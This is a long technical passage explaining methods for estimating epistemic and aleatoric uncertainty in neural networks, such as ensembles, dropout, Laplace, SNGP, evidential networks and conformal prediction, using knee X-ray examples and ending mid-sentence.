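*Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that epistemic uncertainty is higher when the posterior is less concentrated. Nobody can compute the integral over the posterior exactly for a large network, so practical methods average the predictions from a small sample of parameter settings, each called a member.

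### Splitting the uncertainty in two

Entropy measures the uncertainty in a set of probabilities. With two classes, it is 0 bits if one class is certain and 1 bit if both have probability 0.5. The usual split is

$$\underbrace{H(Y)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\,[H(Y \mid \theta)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(Y; \Theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The total is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The aleatoric part is the average of the members' own entropies, because fixing one member removes any doubt about the probabilities themselves. The remainder is the mutual information, which is how much the outcome would reveal about which member is right. Here is the calculation for two members that each give a probability of osteoarthritis:

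| Member A | Member B | Average | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

In the second row, each member's entropy is $-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 = 0.47$ bits, and the other 0.53 bits come from the disagreement. The average prediction is 0.5 in all three cases, so it can't distinguish them on its own.

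Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, explain the difference by considering a second label. Suppose two radiologists independently label the same X-ray, and the first label is positive. In the first row, the probability that the second label is also positive remains 0.5. In the second row, the first label reduces the uncertainty because it makes member A nine times as credible as member B, and the probability rises to $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. Osband and colleagues also prove that a model can score well on single predictions and still lead to decisions no better than random guessing, because some decisions depend on the joint probability of several labels.

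When the model predicts a quantity, variance replaces entropy. Each member $m$ outputs a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$, and the total variance of the $M$ members together is

$$\sigma_*^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m - \mu_*)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

where $\mu_*$ is the average of the means. If two members estimate the width of a joint space as 3 mm and 5 mm, each with a variance of 0.25, the total is 1.25, of which 0.25 is aleatoric and 1.00 epistemic.

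An ordinary network outputs only the mean. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, add a second output for the variance and train both with the loss

$$\frac{\log \sigma^2}{2} + \frac{(y - \mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

A larger variance reduces the penalty for an error but raises the first term, so the network minimizes its loss by predicting the size of its typical errors. A common shortcut omits the variance output and uses only the spread of the means, but this gave worse uncertainty estimates on a toy problem.

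### Five ways to get the members

Deep ensembles, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed in the same paper, need very few changes to ordinary training:

1. Give several networks different random starting weights. The recommended number is five.
2. Train each network on all the training data, in its own random order, with a loss that is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones.
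3. Average the predicted probabilities, and compute the split from the separate ones.

The training loss of a network has many low points, so different starting weights usually lead to different solutions. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried training each network on its own random resample of the data, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, but this reduced performance. An ensemble of five networks takes five times the storage of one network and five times the computation, both in training and for each prediction.

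Monte Carlo dropout gets its ensemble members from a single network. Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step, and developers normally turn it off after training. In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on. The software runs the same X-ray through the network many times, with different units off each time, and treats each run as a member. This requires no more training or storage than one network, but 50 runs take 50 times as long as one.

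Gal and Ghahramani presented Monte Carlo dropout as approximate Bayesian inference, but Osband and colleagues cite later work that found the approximation can be very poor. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues point out that any sensible approximation to the posterior has to depend on the training data, whereas developers often fix the dropout rate in advance. For example, if a weight of 2 is dropped half the time, and the software doubles it the rest of the time to preserve the average, its value is either 0 or 4. The standard deviation is 2 whether the network learned the weight from ten X-rays or ten thousand.

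The Laplace approximation starts from a finished network. It assumes that the posterior is a bell curve centred on the trained weights $\hat\theta$, and gets the width from the curvature of the training loss:

$$p(\theta \mid D) \approx \mathcal{N}(\hat\theta,\, H^{-1})$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss at $\hat\theta$. For a single weight with curvature 100, small changes noticeably worsen the fit, and the standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$, compared with 0.5 for a curvature of 4. A hundred times as much data of the same kind would make the curvature about a hundred times greater and the standard deviation about a tenth as large, so the spread shrinks with more data, as epistemic uncertainty should.

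The software draws several sets of weights from the bell curve and runs the model with each. For a model with a million weights, $H$ would have a trillion entries, so in practice developers simplify the matrix or apply the method only to the last layer. The sampled sets also all lie near one solution, whereas a deep ensemble can find several.

SWAG (stochastic weight averaging–Gaussian), which Maddox and colleagues proposed in 2019, also fits a bell curve to the weights but gets its shape from further training. The developer takes a trained network, continues training at a fairly high, constant learning rate, and records the weights at regular intervals. The weights move around the solution, varying more in directions that hardly affect the loss. The average of the recorded weights gives the centre of the bell curve, and their variation gives its width. The software then draws sets of weights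 from the curve and averages their predictions, as with Laplace. SWAG requires some additional training, storage for the recorded variation, and one run of the network for each set of weights drawn. Networks that normalise their internal activity, as many image networks do, also need another pass through training data for each set.

An epinet is a small network attached to a large one. Osband and colleagues give it a random vector $z$, called the epistemic index, and some of the large network's internal activity $\phi(x)$. The scores are

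$$f(x, z) = \mu(x) + \sigma^L(\phi(x), z) + \sigma^P(\phi(x), z)$$

where $\mu$ is the large network, $\sigma^L$ is trainable, and $\sigma^P$ has random weights that never change. Each value of $z$ gives one member. Training uses an ordinary loss over many values of $z$.

Suppose $z$ is a single number and the fixed part adds $2z$ to the osteoarthritis score for every X-ray. For familiar X-rays, training pushes the trainable part towards adding $-2z$, so the prediction stops varying with $z$. The trainable part has no examples of implants from which to learn this. If it adds nothing for an implant and the large network's score is 0, the predicted probability of osteoarthritis is 0.88 when $z = 1$ and 0.12 when $z = -1$. But if the large network's internal activity for implants resembles that for ordinary joints, the trainable part may cancel the variation there too, and the epinet's predictions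 then won't show that the X-ray is unfamiliar.

Osband and colleagues added an epinet to a frozen image network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The combined network predicted combinations of labels better than an ensemble of 100 networks, though it had fewer parameters than two of those networks. Accuracy on single images hardly changed. This test, run by the method's inventors, measured only how well the probabilities fitted combinations of labels. Each prediction takes one run of the main network and many runs of the epinet. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) used 1,000 values of $z$, with an epinet several orders of magnitude smaller than the main network. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used an epinet for agents that learn only from recorded data.

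| Method | Added training | Work per prediction | Storage | Can developers add it later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of $k$ | $k - 1$ more networks | $k$ full runs | $k$ networks | Yes, by training more networks |
| Monte Carlo dropout | None | $k$ full runs | One network | Only if training used dropout |
| Laplace | Measuring the curvature | $k$ full runs, or one if only the last layer varies | Network and curvature | Yes |
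| SWAG | A further stretch of training | $k$ full runs | Network and recorded variation | Yes |
| Epinet | One small network | One full run and many small ones | Network and epinet | Yes |

Only dropout has to be part of the original training, and many developers use it anyway. The other methods need training data and access to the weights. A hospital that bought its knee model without the data might be able to use only dropout, and only if the supplier had trained the model with it. Evidential and distance-aware networks estimate epistemic uncertainty from a single run instead of repeated ones.

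### Calibration when the data change

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), a large study by researchers at Google and DeepMind, compared several methods for estimating uncertainty. The researchers trained classifiers on images, text and advertising data, then tested them on increasingly altered inputs. For photographs, they used 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. They compared an ensemble of ten networks and Monte Carlo dropout with a single network and with temperature scaling, which divides the network's scores by a constant chosen on unaltered data.

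The table gives the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy among predictions of similar confidence. A quarter of the distorted test sets had errors above the upper quartile.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
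| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling worked well on unaltered data, but its advantage faded as the distortion increased. The ensemble's advantage was clearest on the most distorted test sets. A single network with twice as many filters did no better than the original, so the ensemble's larger size does not explain the result. Five members gave most of the benefit.

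Every method still got worse as the data changed. In a test with DNA sequences, some from types of bacteria missing from the training data, the best method was right less than 65% of the time when its confidence was at least 0.9. The ranking of the methods also varied. On the advertising data, dropout's probabilities were more accurate than the ensemble's when the data was altered most.

The study did not include Laplace, SWAG or epinets. It mainly tested the averaged probabilities, so it cannot show whether the epistemic part of the split measures ignorance. Those probabilities could be well calibrated even if the split attributed the uncertainty to the wrong source.

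Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, tested the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty using ensembles of ten models and Laplace approximations with ten samples. When they increased the training data from 1% to 100% of the available data, the epistemic part fell as expected. But the aleatoric part also started high and fell in three of four cases, although more data cannot make the outcomes less random. When they shrank images to 3 by 3 pixels, accuracy fell sharply, but the epistemic part stayed very low in most cases.

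They also trained classifiers on rectangles and tested them on irregular polygons. Total uncertainty was about five times as high with Laplace as with the ensemble, and nearly all of the increase under Laplace was epistemic. With the ensemble, both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty rose. A hospital that sent cases to a radiologist whenever epistemic uncertainty exceeded 0.2 bits could therefore send very different cases depending on the method.

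In a 2024 benchmark of 19 methods, Mucsányi and colleagues found that estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty ranked inputs in much the same order, with a rank correlation of at least 0.78 on standard tests. They concluded that the two estimates capture the same notion of uncertainty. But Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that the true quantities may also be correlated, for instance if a model makes most of its avoidable errors on ambiguous inputs. In their own benchmark of 14 methods, the ranking of methods depended on the task. Comparison is also harder because Bayesian studies tend to report mutual information and ensemble studies tend to report variance, as Manchingal (2025) observes in *Epistemic Deep Learning*.

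### Disagreement is not the same as ignorance

Wimmer and colleagues also list properties that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should have and show that mutual information lacks some of them. One missing property is that the measure should be highest under complete ignorance. For the untossed coin, where every chance of heads from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, mutual information gives only 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty, and the other 0.72 bits are aleatoric. Someone who knows that a coin has either two heads or two tails, but not which, knows much more about it, yet the epistemic uncertainty is then 1 bit, the maximum.

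A measure of epistemic uncertainty should also stay the same when a distribution shifts without changing width. But mutual information rises from 0.039 to 0.043 bits when a uniform distribution over the chance of heads shifts from between 0.3 and 0.7 to between 0.45 and 0.85. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than lack of knowledge.

Paplhám and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote that criticism, interpret mutual information differently. They show that, for a Bayesian model scored by log loss, it equals the expected regret, which is how much worse the model is expected to do than the best possible predictor. For squared error, the variance of the members' means has the same role. This explains the odd coin values. Someone who knows nothing about the untossed coin predicts 0.5 and loses 1 bit per toss. Someone who knew its exact chance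 of heads would still lose 0.72 bits on average, so that knowledge reduces the loss by only 0.28 bits. For the coin with two identical sides, knowing which side it has would remove the whole loss.

A hospital can therefore reasonably use mutual information to estimate how much better a perfectly informed model would predict, but it is a poor way to detect complete ignorance. The equality also concerns the regret predicted by the model's own posterior, so the estimate will be wrong if the posterior is wrong.

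The aleatoric figure has a related weakness. For the untossed coin, 0.72 bits is only an average over the possibilities, and the true aleatoric uncertainty could be anything from 0 to 1 bit. Wimmer and colleagues argue that the aleatoric estimate is unreliable whenever epistemic uncertainty is present. If a hospital has 50 X-rays of a rare condition, a high aleatoric estimate doesn't prove that collecting more X-rays would be pointless.

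### Whether two categories are enough

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that the problem lies in the categories. Researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for at least four things: how uncertain a model's prediction is, how much more data would change that, how well the model performs, and how much real outcomes vary. These don't always change together. For example, a model with a wrong assumption can become completely certain with unlimited data while outcomes remain random.

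One proposal starts from a decision and its loss. Uncertainty is then the lowest expected loss that any action can achieve under the model's predictions. This is the variance for squared error and the entropy for log loss, so the decision determines which measure to use. The reducible part is the expected fall in uncertainty from new data, so it depends on which data are added. Another 10,000 X-rays without implants might hardly change the knee model's uncertainty about implants, while 200 with implants might remove most of it.

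In this account, mutual information only estimates the long-run reduction in uncertainty, because the model has to simulate future data from its current predictions. Bickford Smith and colleagues tested very simple models whose posterior they could compute exactly and which were guaranteed to converge to the truth with enough data. Even for these models, the estimate could be far off when data were scarce.

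Yet labeling the examples with the highest mutual information works better in practice than labeling those with the highest total entropy, probably because mutual information tracks how much a new label would reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters.

Specifying the loss, the learning method and the source of new data partly answers this criticism, because designers can then divide uncertainty into reducible and irreducible parts. A hospital can keep using the terms "epistemic" and "aleatoric" if it states which X-rays it could collect and what decision the uncertainty estimate is for. It would still need to check the model against real outcomes, since low uncertainty alone is no reason to trust a prediction.

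### Errors that members share

Disagreement cannot reveal a mistake that every member makes. Suppose five networks have all learned to treat a mark left by one scanner as a sign of osteoarthritis. For some X-ray with this mark, all five output a probability of 0.95, although only half of such patients have the disease. The mutual information is 0, but the average loss is 2.2 bits. A model that correctly output 0.5 would have an average loss of 1 bit, so the actual regret is 1.2 bits.

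Disagreement between models can capture variance but not bias, the error that remains after averaging over many possible training sets. Paplhám and colleagues describe work by Jiménez and colleagues (2026), who measured both by retraining models on many datasets generated by an artificial process they knew exactly. Methods that output second-order distributions captured only part of the variance and none of the bias.

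Developers can make ensemble members differ more, for example by adding a fixed random function to each before training, like the fixed part of an epinet. Osband and colleagues found that ensembles needed such functions to do well when data were scarce. The functions help where the data leave the answer open, as with implants, but not with the scanner mark, because the training data push every member towards the same mistake. Training members on X-rays from different hospitals might help if the mark is missing from some of them. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) adds a bias term to the entropy and variance terms, but comparing members' outputs cannot provide this term, because it depends on how the predictions compare with reality.

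Ensemble members may agree more as networks grow, even without more data. Suppose a small network's predicted probability for an implant has a variance of 0.04 across random starts. If a large network behaves like the average of 100 such networks, and their variations are independent, its variance is 0.0004. The estimate of epistemic uncertainty from an ensemble of large networks would then be close to zero, even though none of them was trained on implants.

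This calculation probably assumes too much independence, since the parts of a real network train together. Less disagreement can also be an improvement, if the larger networks have learned features that settle the case. Wimmer and colleagues found a related effect in estimates of aleatoric uncertainty, which fell considerably when they gave each ensemble member more capacity, although the randomness in the data was the same. So a threshold that works for an ensemble of small networks may not suit larger ones. A hospital that upgrades its model would need to set the threshold again, using X-rays that include some unlike the training data.

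## Epistemic uncertainty from a single network

A car camera that takes 30 pictures a second leaves about 33 milliseconds to process each one. A network that needs 10 milliseconds per picture can run only three times on each, too few for a five-network ensemble or 50 runs with dropout on the same processor. A small device may not have the memory for five networks either. An ensemble also keeps any overconfidence that its members share. In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) change the network itself so that a single run gives both a prediction and an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

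### Distance from the training data

Liu and colleagues start by asking what a model should predict for inputs unlike its training data. They imagine an opponent who chooses the true probabilities for those inputs to make the model's loss as large as possible. The best defence is a cautious rule that uses the learned probabilities for familiar inputs and gives every class the same probability for unfamiliar ones. A network trained on trucks and animals should probably still lean towards "truck" for a pickup, and Liu and colleagues accept that equal probabilities aren't always sensible in such cases.

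To follow the rule, a model needs some measure of an input's distance from the training data. An ordinary output layer instead measures distance from the boundary between classes. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process), which replaces that layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance grows with distance from the training examples. With one noise-free example and a standard choice of settings, the variance at distance $d$ is $1 - e^{-d^2}$, which is 0 at the example, 0.63 at distance 1 and 0.98 at distance 2.

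An exact Gaussian process for the 36,369 knee X-rays mentioned earlier would require inverting a matrix with 1.3 billion entries. SNGP uses an approximation:

1. Pass the network's features $h$ through a layer with random weights $W$ and $b$ that never change, to get $D$ new features $\Phi = \sqrt{2\sigma^2/D}\,\cos(Wh + b)$, where $\sigma$ is an adjustable scale.
2. Train the rest of the network as usual, with the score $\Phi^\top\beta$, where $\beta$ is a vector of trainable weights.
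3. During the last pass through the training data, add up the matrix $\Sigma^{-1} = \tau I + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\Phi_i\Phi_i^\top$, where $\tau$ is a constant and $p_i$ is the prediction for example $i$. This matrix records which directions in the feature space the data cover.
4. For a new input, compute the variance $v = \Phi^\top\Sigma\,\Phi$ and divide the score by $\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}$ before converting it to a probability.

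A score of 4 gives a probability of 0.98 when the variance is 0, but only 0.65 when the variance is 100.

### How unfamiliar inputs can look familiar

The Gaussian process receives only the network's features, and training does little to preserve information that does not help classify the training examples. Suppose the last layer of a knee X-ray network represents only the width of the joint space and the size of any bone spurs. An X-ray showing a metal implant could then have the same features as one of a healthy joint, and its variance would be just as low. This problem is known as feature collapse, and *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) says it makes it impossible to detect unfamiliar inputs from high-level features.

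SNGP limits feature collapse by requiring distances between features to reflect distances between inputs:

$$L_1\, d(x, x') \le \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert \le L_2\, d(x, x')$$

The lower bound stops different X-rays from merging, and the upper bound stops slight noise from moving an X-ray far. The method relies on residual blocks, which output their input plus a correction, $x + g(x)$. If the correction can stretch distances by a factor of at most $\alpha$, with $\alpha$ below 1, the block multiplies any distance by a factor between $1-\alpha$ and $1+\alpha$. Spectral normalisation enforces such a limit. At each training step, it estimates the most that each weight matrix can stretch a vector and scales the matrix down if this exceeds a chosen cap.

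The guarantee is loose in a deep network. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and ten blocks, a distance could shrink to a thousandth of its size or grow 58-fold. Most networks also compress an image into fewer numbers, so they cannot preserve every distance. A very strict cap would make each block do little more than copy its input, so Liu and colleagues tune the cap and accept approximate preservation. The result also depends on which distance is preserved. A small scanner mark hardly changes the pixel-by-pixel distance between images, even if the mark is medically misleading.

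*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, ranks SNGP among the strongest single-model methods and says it matches deep ensembles in calibration and in detecting unfamiliar inputs. But SNGP starts from one trained solution, so it misses any disagreement between solutions that fit the data. Liu and colleagues recommend an ensemble of SNGP models when enough compute is available.

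### Fitting a density after training

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, asked whether the Gaussian process was necessary. Their method, DDU, keeps the residual blocks and spectral normalisation but leaves the ordinary output layer in place. After training, the developer runs the training images through the network once and fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features $z$ of each class. The density of a new image's features is

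$$q(z) = \sum_y q(z \mid y)\,q(y),$$

where $q(y)$ is the share of class $y$ in the training data. Low density indicates high epistemic uncertainty. If the density is high, the entropy of the predicted probabilities estimates the aleatoric part. A borderline joint should have high density and high entropy, while an implant should have low density, in which case the user should not rely on the entropy.

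DDU needs both parts because the distributions that best describe the features don't generally give calibrated class probabilities. An earlier method, DUQ, uses only the distance to the nearest class centre. *probly* (2026) classifies this distance as a measure of total uncertainty. Mukhoti and colleagues explain that it cannot separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty because an ambiguous image lies between class centres and so looks far from all of them.

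The table shows how well networks trained on CIFAR-10 distinguished CIFAR-10 test images from images in three other collections. Each figure is an AUC, which here is the chance that an image from the other collection gets a higher uncertainty score than a CIFAR-10 test image.

| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, entropy | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
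| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Ensemble of five, mutual information | 0.972 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

DDU roughly matched the ensemble, though on CIFAR-100 both beat plain entropy by only 0.02. On a harder test with ImageNet classifiers, DDU scored 0.59 and an ensemble of three scored 0.55, both little better than guessing. A network without residual blocks or spectral normalisation scored lower with the same density method, at 0.52, which fits the feature-collapse account.

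The separate density was more useful when many images were ambiguous. Mukhoti and colleagues used models to select which handwritten digits people should label next, from a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. Selecting digits with low density gave 70% accuracy after 240 labels, while selecting by entropy never gave more than about 50%, because ambiguous digits have high entropy no matter how many of them the model has been trained on.

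### Predicting evidence

An evidential network outputs a second-order distribution directly. For $K$ classes it produces $K$ numbers called evidence, none of them negative, and adds 1 to each. The results $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K$ are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over all possible sets of class probabilities. Their sum $\alpha_0$ is the total concentration. The average probability of class $k$ is $\alpha_k/\alpha_0$, and the usual measure of uncertainty is $K/\alpha_0$. For a knee model with three classes (no, mild or severe osteoarthritis), this gives:

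| Evidence | Parameters | Average probabilities | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 3/3 = 1 |
| 10, 1, 1 | 11, 2, 2 | 0.73, 0.13, 0.13 | 3/15 = 0.2 |
| 100, 100, 100 | 101, 101, 101 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 3/303 = 0.01 |

The network should give an implant an output like the top row, and a familiar but ambiguous joint an output like the bottom row. Both rows have the same average probabilities, so only the total concentration distinguishes them.

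Training data contain labels but no record of how much evidence each X-ray deserves. Sensoy and colleagues, who introduced evidential networks in 2018, used the squared error averaged over the Dirichlet distribution. If $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $p_k = \alpha_k/\alpha_0$, this loss is

$$\sum_k (y_k - p_k)^2 + \sum_k \frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{\alpha_0 + 1}$$

They added a penalty on evidence for wrong classes.

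### What the evidential loss rewards

If the Dirichlet parameters are 11, 2 and 2 and the first class is correct, the squared errors add up to 0.107 and the variance term is 0.027, for a loss of 0.133. With parameters of 110, 20 and 20, the average probabilities and squared errors are the same, but the variance term falls to 0.003 and the loss to 0.109. The network can therefore reduce its loss by outputting more evidence, without any additional data.

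*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) shows that when a learner minimises any convex loss averaged over a second-order distribution, it does best by concentrating the whole distribution on a single set of probabilities. This follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the loss at the average prediction is never higher than the average loss. After six heads in ten coin tosses, for example, the learner minimises the loss by being completely certain that the chance of heads is 0.6, just as it would after 6,000 heads in 10,000 tosses. The underlying difficulty is that observed tosses can be used to judge a predicted probability, but the correct amount of uncertainty about that probability is never observed.

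A penalty that pulls the output towards the flat Dirichlet distribution prevents complete certainty, but does not make the uncertainty depend on the amount of data. Suppose a fraction $f_k$ of otherwise identical X-rays has label $k$, and training minimises the average log loss plus $\lambda$ times the divergence from the flat distribution. The minimum is at

$$\alpha_k = 1 + \frac{f_k}{\lambda}, \qquad \alpha_0 = K + \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

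The formula doesn't include the number of X-rays, so with three classes and $\lambda = 0.01$, the uncertainty is $3/103$, or about 0.03, whether there were ten such X-rays or ten thousand. Bayesian updating from a flat prior would correspond to $\lambda = 1/n$, where $n$ is the number of X-rays of that kind. But $n$ differs between common and rare conditions, so a single $\lambda$ for the whole network cannot match them all.

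Two groups confirmed in 2024 that the problem affects evidential networks in use. Shen and colleagues brought many of the published losses into one framework and found that the reported epistemic uncertainty does not vanish even with unlimited data. They suggested treating these networks as detectors of out-of-distribution inputs. Jürgens and colleagues compared evidential estimates with the variation in predictions across models trained on different samples of data, and found that they matched poorly. An evidential network may still output little evidence for an implant, but a loss computed only on familiar X-rays does not require it to.

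### Repairs to evidential networks

PostNet (2020) ties evidence to the training data. It estimates a density $q(z \mid k)$ of the features for each class and sets

$$\alpha_k = 1 + N_k\, q(z \mid k),$$

where $N_k$ is the number of training examples in class $k$. Where the density is near zero, every parameter is near 1 and the uncertainty is near its maximum. Because a density must integrate to 1, the network cannot assign large amounts of evidence to the whole feature space. NatPN, a successor from the same group, uses one density for all classes and also handles counts and continuous quantities. Both methods still depend on features that keep unfamiliar inputs apart from familiar ones. Bengs and colleagues also list PostNet's main loss among those that average over a second-order distribution, so it has the same incentive towards false certainty, though the density limits how far the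 network can follow it.

*Evidential Transformation Network* (Chun, Park and colleagues, 2026) converts a pretrained network. The paper first shows why an ordinary network's scores can't be used directly to measure evidence. Scores of (5, 0, 0) and (105, 100, 100) give the same class probabilities, so ordinary training does not distinguish between them. But if the evidence is $\ln(1 + e^{\text{score}})$, the first set gives an uncertainty of 0.32 and the second 0.01.

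A small extra network takes the original network's last hidden-layer activations and outputs a distribution over a positive scale factor. The original network runs only once, and the software then draws about ten factors, multiplies the scores by each, converts the results to evidence and averages the predictions. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number does not change their order, so the method preserves the original accuracy.

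Chun and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers and on a language model that answered multiple-choice questions. It generally detected unfamiliar inputs better than the other methods they tried. However, mutual information, the part of its output meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, added little. On ImageNet and the question sets, the probability of the top class detected unfamiliar inputs better than mutual information did in all five tests, and on CIFAR-10 the two were almost equal.

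The comparison with other methods also overstates the new method's advantage. The researchers adapted every method on small data sets, so on ImageNet their deep ensemble reached only 27% accuracy, compared with about 80% for the converted network. An ensemble trained on the full data would perform far better. The new method also keeps the type of loss that Shen and colleagues criticised, so its total concentration still depends on a setting the developer chooses.

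### Learning from two labels per input

The coin example suggests another approach, which is to observe the same input more than once. Suppose a model outputs 0.5 for each of 1,000 X-rays. In one hospital, all of them are ambiguous, and any radiologist has an even chance of diagnosing osteoarthritis. In another hospital, half the X-rays show obvious disease and half show healthy joints, but the model cannot tell them apart. With one label each, both hospitals have about 500 positive labels and the model looks equally well calibrated. With labels from two independent radiologists, the hospitals look quite different:

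| | Both positive | Split | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ambiguous | 250 | 500 | 250 |
| Half diseased, half healthy | 500 | 0 | 500 |

If $\theta$ is the true probability of a positive label for a given X-ray, and $p$ is the average of $\theta$ over the group, the chance that both labels are positive is $p^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$. The variance is therefore $0.25 - 0.25 = 0$ in the ambiguous group and $0.50 - 0.25 = 0.25$ in the other. Single labels determine $p$ but not the variance.

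*Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) builds this into training by using pairs of labels for the same input. The model learns to predict the first label from the input alone, and then to predict the second after seeing the first, which the paper calls cheating. As in Osband and colleagues' example of two radiologists, the first label helps predict the second only if the model has more to learn about the input. For an X-ray from the mixed group, the first label moves the prediction from 0.5 to 0 or 1, and the size of this change measures the model's epistemic uncertainty.

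The paper proves that a model is calibrated over pairs exactly when it is second-order calibrated, meaning that its estimated variance matches the actual variance of the true probabilities among inputs it treats alike. This variance gives a confidence interval for the true probability. If the prediction is 0.5 and the variance is 0.01, Chebyshev's inequality implies that at most about 11% of such inputs have a true probability 0.3 or more away from 0.5. For yes-or-no questions, the paper also constructs intervals that remain valid when the model is miscalibrated, provided a separate set of paired labels is available to calibrate them.

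Two labels determine the distribution's mean and variance, and in general $k$ labels determine the averages of $\theta, \theta^2, \dots, \theta^k$. Ahdritz and colleagues developed this into higher-order calibration in 2024. For a model that satisfies it, the estimated aleatoric uncertainty matches the true average aleatoric uncertainty over the inputs with the same prediction.

This is the most direct answer to Bengs and colleagues' objection, because the data now contain information about the spread. It can also catch a mistake that all members of an ensemble share. If every member output 0.5 for the mixed group, the paired labels would still show a variance of 0.25.

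The method has practical limits. Radiologists who trained together may share mistakes, so their labels are not independent, and this inflates the variance. Some outcomes also happen only once. A hospital can ask for a second opinion on an X-ray, but it cannot observe twice whether the same patient needs a new knee within five years. Finally, the calibration holds on average over inputs like those in the data, so it is not guaranteed for an X-ray that shows an implant if none of the labelled X-rays did.

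### Intervals instead of a second-order distribution

A credal set is a set of class probabilities that a model treats as possible, without ranking them by likelihood. For two classes, it is an interval, such as a probability of osteoarthritis between 0.4 and 0.7. For the probability of heads, a coin whose bias is completely unknown gets the interval from 0 to 1, and a coin known to be fair gets the single point 0.5.

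A designer can form probability intervals from an ensemble by taking the lowest and highest probability that any member gives each class. A single network can also output such intervals. Manchingal proposed a network that assigns belief to sets of classes as well as to single classes. If it puts 0.6 on "mild" and 0.4 on "mild or severe", the probability of mild disease is between 0.6 and 1, and the probability of severe disease is between 0 and 0.4. Ten classes form 1,013 sets of two or more, so the network uses only some of them.

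Wang and Chau (2026), in *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation*, start with probability intervals in the training labels. If seven of ten radiologists call an X-ray mild, the label becomes the set of all distributions that give "mild" at least 0.7, with the remaining 0.3 distributed in any way among the classes. The network has two output heads on a shared body. Training assigns the remaining 0.3 to the class that the first head considers least likely, which maximizes that head's loss. For the second head, training assigns it to the class that head considers most likely.

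The prediction is the set of all mixtures of the two heads' outputs. Suppose the heads assign probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.07, 0.03) to mild, no and severe disease. The probability of mild disease then lies between 0.6 and 0.9. The uncertainty score is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two outputs, which is 0.3 here. The midpoint serves as a single prediction when one is needed.

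Wang and Chau distinguish this uncertainty, which comes from imprecise labels, from the uncertainty due to limited training data. Even so, the width of the interval is hard to interpret. If 500 of 1,000 radiologists call a joint mild and 500 call it severe, there is little doubt about how radiologists label it, yet their construction leaves half the probability unassigned. If all the training labels are unanimous, each one becomes a single point, and both heads learn from the same targets. Their outputs may then agree on an implant, even though the training data contained none. The interval can be a useful reason to ask for another opinion even if it doesn't measure the uncertainty due to limited data.

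### Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction also outputs sets, but they contain classes instead of probabilities. It works with any trained classifier:

1. Set aside $n$ labelled cases that played no part in training.
2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct class.
3. Choose an error rate $a$, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and use the one in position $(n+1)(1-a)$, rounded up, as the threshold.
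4. For a new case, include every class whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 cases and an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th score. The guarantee is

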